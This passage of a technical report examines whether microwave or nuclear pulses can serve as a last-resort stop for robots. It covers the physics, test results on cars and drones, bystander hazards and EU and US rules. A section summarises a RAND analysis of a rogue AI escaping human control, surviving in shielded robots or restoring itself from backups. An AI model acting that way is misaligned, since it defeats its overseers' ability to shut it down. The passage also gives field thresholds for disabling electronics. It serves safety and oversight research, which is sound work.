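where f is the frequency in gigahertz, between 0.3 and 10. A 300 V/m field produces about 250 volts at 0.3 GHz, 108 volts at 1 GHz and 22 volts at 10 GHz. Lower frequencies therefore induce more voltage in the cable. Higher frequencies fit more easily through small gaps, and an antenna of a given size can focus them more tightly.

According to electronic.se's *Methodology for destructive HPM testing*, coupling also depends on the frequency, the direction of the beam and its polarisation (the direction of its electric field). A robot that turns round or bends its arm changes its own exposure. The IEC (2002) review of nuclear-pulse effects on civilian equipment reports that some exposures caused no failure, and names geometry and shielding among the reasons results differ.

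### Upset, latch-up and burnout

Digital circuits work at a few volts, so a pulse that induces a few volts can turn a 0 into a 1. The processor may then use a wrong number, skip an instruction or freeze. This temporary malfunction is called an upset, and a reset clears it. Radasky and Savage warn that modern equipment may not recover from an upset until a person intervenes.

Latch-up is more serious. The way most chips are made leaves a structure in them that can act as a switch between the power supply and ground. In latch-up, a voltage spike turns this switch on, and the switch stays on after the spike has passed. Only cutting the chip's power turns it off, so restarting the software doesn't help. If nothing limits the current, the chip overheats.

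Burnout is permanent damage that occurs at some tens of volts, when insulating layers break down and tiny conductors melt. The pulse often supplies only a small part of the energy, because once it has opened a path through the chip, the robot's own battery can send far more current along it. The Congressional Research Service reports that equipment may fail minutes, days or even weeks after exposure to microwaves, so a robot that restarts normally after a pulse may still be unsafe.

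The same fault has different consequences in different parts of the robot:

| Part | Upset | Latch-up | Burnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Wrong commands, a freeze or a restart | No response until its power goes off | No further commands |
| Motor drive | Torque drops out or comes at the wrong moment | The drive stops responding to commands | Usually no controlled torque; the motor may lock |
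| Sensor | A false or missing reading | A reading that never changes | No signal, or a false one |
| Battery manager | Needless disconnection of the battery, or a missed fault | No protection against overheating or overcharging | The battery stays connected or disconnected |

The best result of a pulse on a wheeled robot is a dead motor drive or a disconnected battery, because the motors then lose torque and any spring-applied brakes close. The same failure makes a humanoid or a drone fall. If the pulse freezes the processor but leaves the motor drives working, the result can be worse than no pulse at all, because some drives keep carrying out the last command they received.

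Ordinary radio signals can also upset safety equipment. Radasky and Savage describe how early anti-lock brakes in Germany malfunctioned when drivers braked while passing a radio transmitter near the motorway. Mesh screening solved the problem. In another case, a heart monitor and defibrillator shut down whenever the ambulance crew used the vehicle's radio, and the patient died.

A pulse can hit a robot's safety circuits as well as the rest of its electronics. Two stop channels, a runtime monitor and the planner may all fail within the same microsecond, in what is called a common-cause failure. Fail-safe design still helps. If the pulse burns out the radio receiver but leaves the watchdog working, the watchdog stops the robot as it would after any lost signal. But if the pulse leaves a safety output stuck on, the robot has lost its emergency stop and may still be moving.

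### How the field weakens with distance

Suppose a transmitter sends out P watts and its antenna concentrates them G times more strongly in the direction of the target than an antenna that radiates equally in all directions. At a distance of r metres, the power has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πr², so each square metre of the beam carries

S = PG/(4πr²)

The field is the square root of 377 × S. Since 377 is very nearly 120π, this simplifies to

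E = √(30PG)/r

Doubling the distance halves the field, and doubling the field at a given distance takes four times the power.

Jafari and Anbarjafari assume a steady 25-kilowatt beam with a gain of 21.2 decibels, which makes G about 132. At 20 metres the formula gives

√(30 × 25,000 × 132)/20 ≈ 497 V/m

The reported field strength is 495 V/m at 20 metres and 247 V/m at 40 metres, so the formula and the simulation agree apart from rounding. The formula applies only in the far field, which begins about 6 metres from this antenna.

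They also assume a field at which each of five drone parts has an even chance of permanent damage. The formula converts these fields into distances:

| Part | Assumed field for a 50% chance of damage | Distance at which the beam has that strength |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation receiver | 150 V/m | 66 m |
| Camera | 200 V/m | 50 m |
| Flight controller | 250 V/m | 40 m |
| Motor controller | 300 V/m | 33 m |
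| Battery manager | 350 V/m | 28 m |

If this order is right, the pulse would disable a robot's sensors before its motor controller. At 45 metres, the beam would probably destroy the navigation receiver and the camera, but the motor controller would have about a four in five chance of surviving. A misbehaving robot could then still move but be unable to determine its position. Jafari and Anbarjafari count the loss of any one of the five parts as success because they argue that a drone without navigation comes down out of control. That is doubtful even for drones, since many can hover without satellite navigation, and a ground robot can keep driving.

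Next, they simulated 10,000 shots, randomly varying the aim and the drone's angle and toughness. The average field at 20 metres fell to 306 V/m. They report a 51.4 per cent chance of success at 20 metres and 13.1 per cent at 40, but the code printed in the paper compares the field only with the motor controller's threshold. At the average fields they report, their formula for damage to any of the five parts gives almost 100 per cent at 20 metres and about 72 per cent at 40. The published percentages therefore seem to be the chance of destroying the motor controller, which is the more useful figure for stopping the drone.

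The beam is also a hazard to people. Jafari and Anbarjafari calculate that it exceeds the international exposure limit for the public out to 161 metres and the limit for trained workers out to 72 metres. A person pinned by a robot 20 metres from the antenna would receive about 65 times the public limit. The limits apply to average exposure over time, so a very short burst is less dangerous than that ratio suggests. But the beam is 7.5 metres wide at 30 metres, so an operator could not hit the robot without also hitting the person.

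### Shielding and immunity tests

A closed metal casing reflects and absorbs most of the field. A shield rated at A decibels (dB) divides the field by 10^(A/20), so a 40 dB shield reduces it a hundredfold, from 495 V/m to about 5 V/m. Because power rises with the square of the field, producing the original field inside the casing would take 10,000 times the power, or 250 megawatts instead of 25 kilowatts. Moving the antenna closer is no easier, because it would have to be 100 times nearer, at 20 centimetres, where the far-field formula no longer holds.

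Manufacturers test electronics against much weaker fields, such as those from phones and radio transmitters. The IEC's general standards typically require household equipment to keep working at 3 V/m and industrial equipment at 10 V/m, at frequencies up to 1 GHz. Safety-related industrial equipment is typically tested at 20 V/m in that range, but at only about 3 V/m near 2.45 GHz. A safety device is allowed to stop working during such a test, as long as it ends up in a defined safe state.

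Unshielded electronics 20 metres from the simulated beam would be exposed to a field about 165 times the 3 V/m test level. Behind a 40 dB shield, the field would be less than twice the test level, and many ordinary parts would probably keep working. Passing the test shows only that a device tolerated the test field. The device may fail just above that level or only far above it.

Robots rarely have a continuous metal shell, because cameras need windows and joints need gaps. Every cable that passes through the casing can also carry energy inside. If one poorly filtered cable lets in a tenth of the outside field, the electronics near it are exposed to about 50 V/m, however well the rest of the casing shields them. The Congressional Research Service notes that such entry points need special filters or surge protectors, and that most lightning arresters react too slowly for E1. It reports that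 protection adds 2 to 3 per cent to the price of equipment if engineers include it from the start, and 3 to 10 per cent for military equipment if they add it later.

Shielding is also good safety practice because it keeps stray radio signals from disrupting a robot's brakes or sensors. But it makes the robot harder to stop with a pulse, whether a designer added it to prevent interference or an owner added it to prevent anyone from stopping the robot. A pulse works best on cheap, poorly protected machines, so the owner of a well-shielded robot would have to rely on the wired stop.

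### The chance that one pulse works

Khalil, Wang and Choi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Performance Modeling of High-Power Microwave Counter-UAV Engagements*, treat the outcome of each pulse as a matter of chance. Their model includes the drone's movements, errors in aim, rain and differences in the toughness of the target. It gives the probability that a pulse delivering energy E disables the drone as

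P = 1 / (1 + (E₀/E)^β)

where E₀ is the energy at which the chance is one half and β sets how sharply the chance rises around it.

For a vulnerable drone, with E₀ at 0.01 joules, the paper reports a chance of success of about 0.4 per pulse. At 1,000 pulses a second, the chance that at least one pulse works passes 99 per cent within a tenth of a second. For a hardened drone, with E₀ ten times higher at 0.1 joules, the paper's summary gives a chance of 0.00022 per pulse, but its results section gives 0.007. After 1,000 pulses, the lower figure gives a 20 per cent chance of success and the higher one 99.9 per cent.

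Both totals assume that each pulse is an independent attempt. If the first pulse fails because the drone's wiring lies at an unfavourable angle, the next one, a thousandth of a second later, will probably fail for the same reason. Khalil and colleagues offer a correction for this. If ρ is the correlation between one pulse and the next, N pulses count as only about

N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.99, 1,000 pulses count as five, and the 20 per cent chance drops to about 0.1 per cent.

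Khalil and colleagues chose E₀ and β to fit ranges reported in the literature, and they say they did not measure either on a particular drone. Their baseline β of 50 makes the threshold so sharp that about 9 per cent more energy raises the chance from 10 per cent to 90, although real drones differ far more than that in their wiring and casings. The calculation closely matches their computer simulations, but this confirms only the mathematics, because the simulations use the same assumptions.

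The published inputs also don't produce the headline results. The transmitter emits 200 kilowatts for half a microsecond, or 0.1 joules per pulse. By the paper's own formula, a drone at the stated distance of one kilometre would receive about 13 billionths of a joule, even with a perfect antenna. That is less than 1/700,000 of the threshold for the vulnerable drone, so the predicted chance should be practically zero. The percentages are therefore no guide to what a real system could do. The paper's simpler relationships still hold because they follow from the physics of radio waves. The energy received is proportional to the transmitted power and the length of the pulse, and it drops to a quarter when the distance doubles.

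### Why the quoted thresholds differ so much

Published figures for the field that "disables electronics" range from tens of volts per metre to tens of thousands. Most of them describe different events:

| Field | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 30 V/m | Lowest reported upset of unshielded computer equipment | Measurement |
| 150–350 V/m | Permanent damage to drone parts in a steady beam | Assumption in a simulation |
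| About 300 V/m | Upset of newer personal computers | Measurement |
| About 2,000 V/m | Effects on cash machines from pulses of about 0.2 nanoseconds | Measurement |
| 15,000–24,000 V/m | Permanent damage to cars | Measurement |
| 50,000 V/m | Benchmark for E1, with no particular effect implied | Official test level |

Part of the spread comes from what counts as failure, since burning out a chip takes far more than making it miscount. The waveform also matters. In tests of a computer motherboard that Radasky and Savage summarise, faster pulses caused faults at lower peak fields, while the number of pulses per second made little difference. A steady beam can also overheat a component that would survive a single pulse with the same peak. Results also depend on whether a laboratory tests a bare circuit board or a complete machine in its casing.

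The simulated damage thresholds are the most doubtful. Four of the five lie at or below the level that merely upset newer computers, and the measured damage to cars began at a field more than 40 times higher than the highest of them. A small drone in a plastic shell is certainly easier to damage than a car, and a navigation receiver is easier to damage than an engine computer, but it is unknown whether that explains the whole gap. Jafari and Anbarjafari acknowledge that their thresholds come from different experiments on different devices, and they leave tests on real drones to future work.

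Tests at high field strengths cover only a small fraction of the possible frequencies and angles, according to *Susceptibility of electronic systems to high-power microwaves* (Bäckström and Lövstrand, 2004), which summarises more than a decade of Swedish tests. A machine that survived every shot may still be vulnerable at an untested angle. Engineers can use weak, harmless fields to measure how much energy reaches a circuit, because at low levels the induced voltage is proportional to the field. They can't use those tests to predict when the circuit will burn out, because this relationship no longer holds once components begin to break down. According to electronic.se's *Standards, Methods and Issues of Destructive High-Power Microwave Testing*, no complete standard method yet exists for testing complex systems against high-power microwaves. Finding the field that reliably stops a particular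 model of robot requires exposing several of them, in different poses and while they are moving, and expecting to destroy some.

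## What tests show about disabling vehicles, drones and robots with pulses

Several groups have tested pulses and microwave beams on cars, trucks and drones and published at least some of the results. Cars resemble ground robots in having a battery, many small computers, long wiring and a metal body with openings. Most of the groups wanted to find the weakest field that causes a malfunction, or to show that a weapon works. A last-resort stop needs a field that stops nearly every machine it hits, which is harder to establish.

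### Cars and trucks in a pulse simulator

The US Congress set up the EMP Commission to assess the threat of a nuclear pulse. For its report *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008), testers put 37 cars built between 1986 and 2002 and 18 trucks built between 1991 and 2003 in a pulse simulator. They exposed each vehicle to increasingly strong pulses, with the engine off and with it running, until it did anything unusual or the pulses reached the simulator's limit of about 50,000 volts per metre (V/m).

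| Result with the engine running | Cars | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Engine stopped | 3 | 3 |
| Dashboard electronics damaged | 1 | 0 |
| Minor malfunction, such as blinking lights | 25 | 10 |
| No response | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 37 | 18 |

The three cars stalled at field strengths of about 30,000 V/m or above, and in traffic their drivers would have had to restart them. Two of the three stalled trucks restarted at once, and the third needed a tow to a garage. The pulses did not affect vehicles with their engines off.

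Because the testers stopped at the first anomaly, the results don't show how many vehicles would have stalled in stronger fields. If a car's dashboard lights blinked at 28,000 V/m, for example, the testers recorded a minor malfunction and ended the test, so nobody knows whether the engine would have stalled at 35,000. The same is true of 26 of the 37 cars. At the simulator's full strength, anywhere from 3 to 29 cars (8 to 78 per cent) could have stalled. For the trucks, the range is 3 to 13 out of 18 (17 to 72 per cent). The Commission predicts serious effects in "approximately 10 percent or more" of cars above 25,000 V/m, which is consistent with most of the possible outcomes because it sets no upper limit.

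The procedure gives better evidence about weak fields. The Commission expects few effects in cars below 25,000 V/m or in trucks below 12,000 V/m. Ending the tests early doesn't weaken those estimates, because the testers recorded the first anomaly in every vehicle that had one.

The Commission seems to have chosen this procedure for financial reasons. According to electrical engineer Jerry Emanuelson's *EMP Effects on Vehicles*, it had to borrow the vehicles from other government agencies and return them in good condition. He calls the tests the most comprehensive on vehicles but very poorly done, and says the Commission's staff disagreed about how to report them. This is one engineer's account, although it fits the published procedure.

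Thirteen of the 55 vehicles, nearly a quarter, kept running with no response to the strongest field the simulator could produce (last row of the table). This is the most useful result for anyone who hopes to stop a machine with a pulse. Newer vehicles might be more or less vulnerable. Emanuelson points out that they contain many more microprocessors, with smaller components that work at lower voltages, but the Commission notes that carmakers have also improved their protection against interference.

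A heavy metal body doesn't guarantee protection. The Commission cites a Swiss test in which fields of up to 25,000 V/m repeatedly burnt out control electronics deep inside an 80-ton locomotive. Emanuelson warns that moving one wire or rerouting a cable can dramatically change a car's sensitivity. A robot arm's cables shift every time it moves, so one successful test on a robot would be weak evidence that the next pulse would work.

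### Microwave devices for stopping cars

A microwave transmitter can send energy for seconds, while the fast part of a nuclear pulse lasts a fraction of a microsecond. In microwave tests, permanent damage to cars began at about 15,000 V/m, half the field at which the Commission's first cars only stalled. But as Bäckström and Lövstrand noted, testers can try only a few of the possible frequencies and angles, and a device for use on the road has to work from any angle.

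The British company E2V built RF Safe-Stop for police and military use. The trade magazine Interference Technology describes it as a small radar transmitter whose pulses enter a car's wiring and disrupt its electronics until the engine stalls. In a demonstration for the BBC, the car's instruments malfunctioned, its engine cut out and it coasted to a stop. E2V's product manager said that pressing a button typically produces a five-second burst and that the engine normally stops within three seconds. If the driver tries to restart it, the operator fires again.

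Three seconds is a long time for an emergency stop, because a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 42 metres before its engine dies and then coasts further. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 4.5 metres in that time.

According to Physics Today's *Projects under way to remotely shut down vehicles using radio waves* (2013), the E2V device forces the engine's control computer to reset repeatedly. The European Commission gave €4.3 million to a second project, SAVELEC, which was still in the research stage at the time. The goal of both projects was to stop the engine without destroying the electronics or affecting the steering and brakes.

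This approach suits a car because a driver can still steer and brake without the engine. It suits a walking robot less well because the same leg motors move it, turn it and keep it upright. The effect also lacks the most important feature of an emergency stop, which is staying in force until a person resets it. After the transmitter stops, a driver must restart a car's engine, but a robot's computer may restart by itself.

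### Drones that fall together

Drones have given pulse and microwave weapons their most impressive results:

| Trial | What the weapon brought down | Who reported the result |
|---|---|---|
| Leonidas, 2025 | 49 drones with one burst | Maker |
| UK radio-frequency weapon, Wales, 2025 | Two swarms in one engagement; over 100 drones in all trials | UK defence ministry |
| RapidDestroyer, England, April 2026 | 80 quadcopters, one at a time | Maker |
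| US Army prototype based on Leonidas, New Mexico, June 2026 | All 12 drones in a swarm | Press |

The figure of 49 comes from Epirus (2026), the American maker of the Leonidas high-power microwave weapon. Rozouvan (2025), in *UK radio frequency directed energy weapon downs first UAV swarm in test*, repeats the defence ministry's figures for the trial in Wales. Scoles (2026), in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*, reports that the US defence secretary watched the New Mexico demonstration at White Sands Missile Range.

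RapidDestroyer is a radio-frequency weapon from Thales in the UK. Thales says it is designed to counter swarms and has added a four-panel emitter that concentrates more energy on the target. HuffPost's *Derriba 80 drones sin disparar un solo misil* quotes the company as claiming that every drone failed almost immediately and could not attack again. However, the trial used one-kilogram quadcopters and did not include a swarm, according to Barton (2026) in *Thales tests RapidDestroyer radio frequency weapon against quadcopters*.

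The trials show that microwaves can bring down small drones, including many at once. They don't establish how often this works, because the published accounts of the first three trials give the number of drones that fell but not the number of shots that failed. One burst that hits 49 drones is also not equivalent to 49 independent tests. If the drones are the same model and fly at similar angles, a burst that brings down one will probably bring down most of the others, and a burst at a less favourable angle might bring down none.

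Range is another limit. After the Welsh trial, a soldier who had used the weapon told the British procurement agency Defence Equipment & Support that its range and power could improve. Libertatea's *RapidDestroyer, sistemul dezvoltat de Thales pentru a anihila roiuri întregi de drone* gives a maximum range of about a kilometre and a cost of ten pence per shot. The 25-kilowatt beam simulated by Jafari and Anbarjafari became unreliable at only 40 metres, but a real weapon may be much stronger, and it doesn't need to burn out a motor controller if a brief malfunction makes the drone crash.

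Range falls quickly as these weapons get smaller. Epirus's chief executive says that a medium-sized Leonidas has about a third of the power and range of the large one, according to The Vanguard USA's *Epirus*. Cutting only the power to a third would leave 58 per cent of the range. The smaller antenna focuses the beam less tightly, which would account for the rest of the loss. A transmitter that a security guard could carry would probably have to be very close to a robot to disable it.

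Accounts differ on whether pulses can disable drones steered through an optical fibre. Epirus claims that Leonidas defeats them, while Libertatea lists them among the drones that may resist RapidDestroyer. A fibre protects the control link from jamming and removes one antenna through which energy could enter, but it does not protect the motor wiring. Epirus's claim is therefore plausible, but the company published no test data with it.

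### Why a ground robot is harder to stop

Even a brief loss of control can destroy a flying drone. Without air resistance, it would fall 50 metres in about 3.2 seconds. If its flight controller takes five seconds to restart, the drone crashes before it can recover from a fault that was only temporary. A wheeled robot with the same fault stands still for five seconds and may then carry on.

The drone is also easier to hit, because it has open sky around it, whereas a ground robot may be behind a wall, a shelf or the person it has injured. The drone is harder to shield too, because shielding adds weight. A closed box of one-millimetre aluminium sheet, 20 centimetres on each side, weighs about 650 grams, which would be a heavy load for one of the quadcopters in the Thales trial. Covering two square metres of a 70-kilogram ground robot with the same sheet adds 5.4 kilograms, or 8 per cent of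 its weight. Metal foil would be much lighter, but it tears easily and is hard to seal at the joins.

Some ground robots already have substantial shielding against electromagnetic interference. L3Harris says its T7 and T4 bomb-disposal robots have conductive enclosures around their electronics, and that the T7 also has wire mesh in its headlights and camera lenses. The T7 needs this shielding because it works beside powerful jammers and can carry one. According to the company, unshielded robots may shut down mid-mission, move erratically or fire the disruptors they use to break open bombs. L3Harris sells shielded robots and gives no test data, but these failures would be expected if interference disrupted a robot's processors and motor drives.

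None of the trials in the table involved a ground robot or a humanoid. Epirus advertises Leonidas as effective against electronic threats beyond drones, again without publishing measurements. Ground robots may have been tested privately. Emanuelson reproduces a White Sands press release about carmakers who tested their vehicles there, barred the press and sometimes brought the cars wrapped in brown paper.

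### What a robot may do after a hit

In the best case, a pulse cuts the current to the spring-applied brakes of a robot arm or wheeled robot, and the brakes lock. But power transistors commonly fail as short circuits, and if the one feeding the brake does so, current keeps flowing and the brake stays released.

A humanoid disabled by a pulse falls, as it would after a power cut, but the fall can be less predictable. If the left leg's drives fail a tenth of a second before the right leg's, the right leg may still be pushing when the body starts to tip.

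Another robot may freeze with its motors energised because its main computer has hung while the drives hold each joint at the last position they received. It looks the same as a robot whose brakes have closed. If the computer recovers, or a watchdog restarts it, the joints can move again without warning. Someone who has walked up to disconnect the battery would be within reach of the arms.

Rebooting can also return the robot to its task. The telepresence robot NimbRo recovers from a crashed computer in less than a minute, which helps in a competition but would be dangerous after a last-resort stop. Designers can keep the robot stopped with a relay that latches open until a person closes it by hand. Storing the stop command in the computer's memory would be less dependable, because the pulse could erase it.

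The EMP Commission's tests on traffic lights suggest a worse possibility, in which the computer keeps running with altered data. The testers used one controller of a type found at about 80 per cent of signalled American junctions and replaced its circuit cards as the pulses damaged them. They observed four effects:

| Field | What the traffic lights did |
|---|---|
| 1,000–5,000 V/m | Jumped from green to red without yellow, then recovered after one cycle |
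| 5,000–10,000 V/m | Kept cycling, but with different timings from those programmed |
| 10,000–15,000 V/m | Never gave the side street a green light |
| 10,000–15,000 V/m | Flashed in all directions |

In the second case, the lights kept working but with the wrong timings until someone reset or repaired the controller. A pulse meant to stop a robot could similarly corrupt its speed limit or joint calibration and leave it running on the wrong values.

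The traffic-light controller never showed green in conflicting directions during the tests, which is also somewhat reassuring. A machine that checks its outputs against a simple rule can fail in a tolerable way even when its program has gone wrong. But this result comes from one controller, and a robot has many more dangerous states than a road junction.

Finally, the pulse could disable the robot's stop circuit along with its computer. The Commission found that if a modern diesel locomotive loses all its computers, the driver can still stop the train with an emergency brake that uses no electricity. The closest equivalent on a robot is a switch or plug that a person pulls to disconnect the battery.

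Because a pulse can disable other safeguards, the order in which people use them matters. Suppose that a wired stop works 99 times in 100 and a pulse works half the time. Suppose also that half of the failed pulses leave the robot moving and its wired stop dead. If people try the wired stop first and the pulse second, both fail once in 200 emergencies. If they fire the pulse first, the robot keeps moving in about one emergency in four:

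0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.25

Good fail-safe wiring would make that kind of damage rarer, but the pulse should still come after every stop that it could disable.

### A pulse generator inside the robot

A designer could avoid the problems of range, aim and shielding by building the pulse generator into the robot. If a watchdog or runtime monitor detected trouble, it would discharge a capacitor into an antenna beside the main computer. The robot's metal casing would help by keeping most of the energy inside.

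But the same trigger could disconnect the battery instead. The usual device is a contactor, a switch that a spring opens when its holding current stops. A pyrotechnic disconnect is faster and harder to reverse. It uses a small explosive charge to drive a blade through the battery's main conductor, cutting it within a few milliseconds. Some electric cars have one that fires in a crash.

Either device removes the energy that moves the robot. The motor drives' capacitors keep a small amount, but 2,000 microfarads at 48 volts hold only about 2.3 joules, which a 200-watt motor uses up in about a hundredth of a second. A pulse leaves the battery connected and relies on damaging the right parts. After a pulse, someone may have to disconnect the battery anyway. Emanuelson reports that most of the Commission's vehicles that did not restart immediately had chips in latch-up, and that briefly disconnecting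 the battery cleared it.

The pulse might still be useful as a backup for a contactor whose contacts have welded together. Suppose, for illustration, that the trigger fails once in 100,000 emergencies, the contactor once in 10,000, the pyrotechnic disconnect once in 1,000 and the pulse once in four. If these failures are independent, the results are:

| Equipment behind the trigger | The robot keeps moving about once in |
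|---|---|
| Pulse generator alone | 4 emergencies |
| Contactor alone | 9,100 |
| Contactor and pulse generator | 28,600 |
| Contactor and pyrotechnic disconnect | 99,000 |

Adding a pulse to the contactor prevents some failures, but adding a second way of cutting the conductor prevents many more. With both disconnects fitted, nearly all the remaining failures come from the trigger, so the trigger is the next part to improve.

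Unlike the disconnects, the pulse can also destroy the records that investigators need to find out what went wrong, and damage the electronics that would report whether the battery is disconnected. A pyrotechnic disconnect works only once, so it must be replaced after every false trip and can't be tested by firing it once installed, whereas an owner can test a contactor every morning. Most robots would do best with a contactor for ordinary use and a pyrotechnic disconnect as a backup.

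A built-in pulse could disable a computer that has its own small battery, which a disconnect on the main battery would leave running. But that computer can't push anyone without motors, and a second disconnect on the small battery would be simpler. A built-in pulse also doesn't help against a robot that tampers with its own safeguards, since a robot that can bridge the disconnect's contactor can also unplug a pulse generator. Pulses therefore make most sense from outside, against a machine whose owner has fitted no working stop or has removed it.

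### Bystanders, their equipment and their implants

An external pulse reaches everything in its path. During the RF Safe-Stop demonstration, the bursts also affected digital audio and video recorders inside the car. In a real emergency, a pulse could cut off a phone call for an ambulance or stop a camera that is recording the incident.

In open air, the beam that Jafari and Anbarjafari simulated would weaken to 10 V/m, a typical test level for industrial equipment, at about one kilometre. It would reach the household level of 3 V/m at about 3.3 kilometres. Many devices would tolerate more than their test level, and walls would absorb part of the energy. Even so, a person aiming at a robot across a street would also expose the offices and flats behind it to fields that their equipment may never have had to withstand.

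Medical implants are the most serious concern. A pacemaker senses the heart's own signals through a wire and triggers a beat when one is missing. If interference registers as heartbeats, the pacemaker may not trigger a beat that the wearer needs. Body tissue weakens microwaves, and modern implants have filters, so a short burst might do no harm, but there is little evidence. E2V says that RF Safe-Stop poses no threat to cardiac devices, but Interference Technology reports this claim without test results. The claim also concerns only one device, aimed at cars, and does not cover insulin pumps, hearing implants or a stronger beam aimed at a robot that is holding someone.

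This rules out a pulse in many of the places where people would most want a last-resort stop. A robot that lifts patients, for example, works among implants, infusion pumps and heart monitors. Justin Bronk, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, considers RapidDestroyer ideal for isolated bases and ships but less suitable for places such as airports, according to Libertatea.

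Makers try to limit harm by controlling the beam. Epirus says operators can define safe zones for Leonidas in software. This claim is reasonable in open country, because an antenna made of many small transmitters can steer its beam and switch it off in chosen directions. Indoors, however, metal shelves and lift doors reflect microwaves into unintended areas.

A pulse that stops vehicles can also cause accidents. The EMP Commission expects that stalled engines, and even minor malfunctions that distract drivers, would cause crashes that damage many more vehicles than the pulse itself. A stalled delivery robot on a pavement is less dangerous than a stalled truck on a motorway, but the same beam can hit both.

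People can also pick the wrong target. Scoles describes two incidents in Texas in 2026 that raise this problem, though they involved laser weapons rather than pulses. In February, the border agency fired at a supposedly threatening drone that may have been a party balloon. The airspace around El Paso's airport had to close because the agency had not coordinated with the aviation authority. Two weeks later, the military shot down a drone belonging to the border agency. An emergency stop button on a robot's body makes this mistake much less likely, because the person has to touch the machine they want to stop.

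More evidence about using pulses near civilians may come soon. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*, reports that the Pentagon has chosen the first systems for a counter-drone programme inside the United States, and Epirus says that Leonidas is one of them. According to Scoles, the programme covers five bases and will help the military coordinate with the aviation authority. The programme targets drones in the air, so it will provide little evidence about robots in corridors.

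### Nuclear pulses against a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), considers the most extreme version of this idea, which is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that their pulses destroy the electronics a rogue AI runs on. Vermeer calls an AI rogue if it operates outside human control and in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. The paper deals only with the worst case, in which such an AI has spread or is likely to spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer examines this option because the United States could carry it out alone, quickly and over a very large area. He leaves out microwave weapons because they would be hard to use on a global scale.

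A weapon has to explode less than 100 kilometres up to produce the peak field of about 50,000 V/m on the ground. The pulse then affects more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area receives less than half the peak field, and only about 100,000 square kilometres receive more than three-quarters of it. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States, which has an area of about 8 million square kilometres, at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be separated by pauses of unknown length, because each one ionises the air that the next pulse depends on.

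Vermeer argues that the plan could work only if four assumptions all held.

The first is that the pulse would do enough damage. He thinks only setting off a real one could settle this, because shielding, orientation and built-in protection vary so much. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, so three-quarters of the peak, or 37,500 V/m, would become 3,750 V/m inside. The EMP Commission expects ordinary computer equipment to start malfunctioning at 4,000 to 8,000 V/m and to suffer damage at 8,000 to 16,000 V/m. Computers in such a building might therefore keep running even directly beneath an explosion, unless the pulse came in along their cables or cut off their electricity.

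The second assumption is that the attacker has enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them. Vermeer thinks this is realistic for a short list of targets, such as all the data centres in one country. A global attack would be much harder because it could take hundreds of explosions.

The third is that the attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight it. Vermeer warns that the AI might survive in shielded robots or restore itself from backups after people had lost the computers, communications and electricity they needed to respond.

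The Commission's measurements suggest that a pulse would probably disable civilian systems while leaving a shielded robot working. Traffic-light controllers began to fail at 1,000 to 5,000 V/m, and the Commission expects railway signals to fail from about 1,000 V/m. A shield that reduces the field a hundredfold would cut a peak of 50,000 V/m to 500 V/m for the robot behind it. Civilian systems would also fail well beyond the target area, since traffic lights can fail at a tenth of the peak field or less. Older machines can fail too. Emanuelson describes Soviet nuclear tests over Kazakhstan in 1962 that burnt out rugged diesel generators with no electronic chips, probably because they were attached to long external wires, which a robot running on its battery doesn't have.

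The fourth assumption is that other nuclear powers would not strike back. Unless they had agreed beforehand and received a credible signal of what the explosions were for, the explosions would look to them like the start of a nuclear war.

Vermeer concludes that the four assumptions are very unlikely to all hold at once, especially if the attack has to be global, and that a nuclear pulse may not be a workable option. If people can identify the machines they need to stop, he prefers less destructive measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres or a region. That would also stop robots that depend on those data centres for instructions, but robots with onboard computers would keep going until their batteries ran down.

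## Who must fit a stop, who may use it and who answers for it

An emergency stop is useful only if someone has installed it and a person who sees the danger is allowed to use it. The law covers part of this, most fully in the European Union, where the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, requires most machines sold there to have at least one emergency stop. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

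### The duty to fit a stop

Under the regulation, the stop control must be easy to see, quick to reach and working in every operating mode. It must end the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating further risks. Hand-held machines need no emergency stop, and neither does a machine whose risk a stop would not reduce. A halt that ends with a humanoid sitting down does reduce the risk, so its maker would have a weak argument for claiming that exemption on the ground that a humanoid without power falls on people.

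Other clauses concern the control system. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. A faulty radio link must not cause danger, and the controls must withstand foreseeable attacks. If a machine's behaviour changes through learning, its controls must confine it to a defined task and movement space. Software alone might fail to keep a robot inside that space, so a maker who adds a separate position sensor or a physical barrier has a stronger case that the machine complies.

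Autonomous mobile machines also need a supervisory function that lets a person stop the machine from a distance, restart it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not run while this function is off. The rule works like a heartbeat signal and has the same limits.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires that the people overseeing an AI system the Act classes as high-risk be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to detect anomalies and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. The article gives these powers to overseers whom the system's user appoints, so it does not give passers-by a right to stop the system.

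An amending law has postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Weapons fall outside the Machinery Regulation. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, governs the department's autonomous weapons. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the department commits to being able to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break it off or request further operator input. If an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon loses its radio link, it must not choose new targets by itself. This rule withdraws permission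 to fire but lets the machine keep moving, which makes sense for an aircraft that has to get home. The directive is department policy, so a later defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress.

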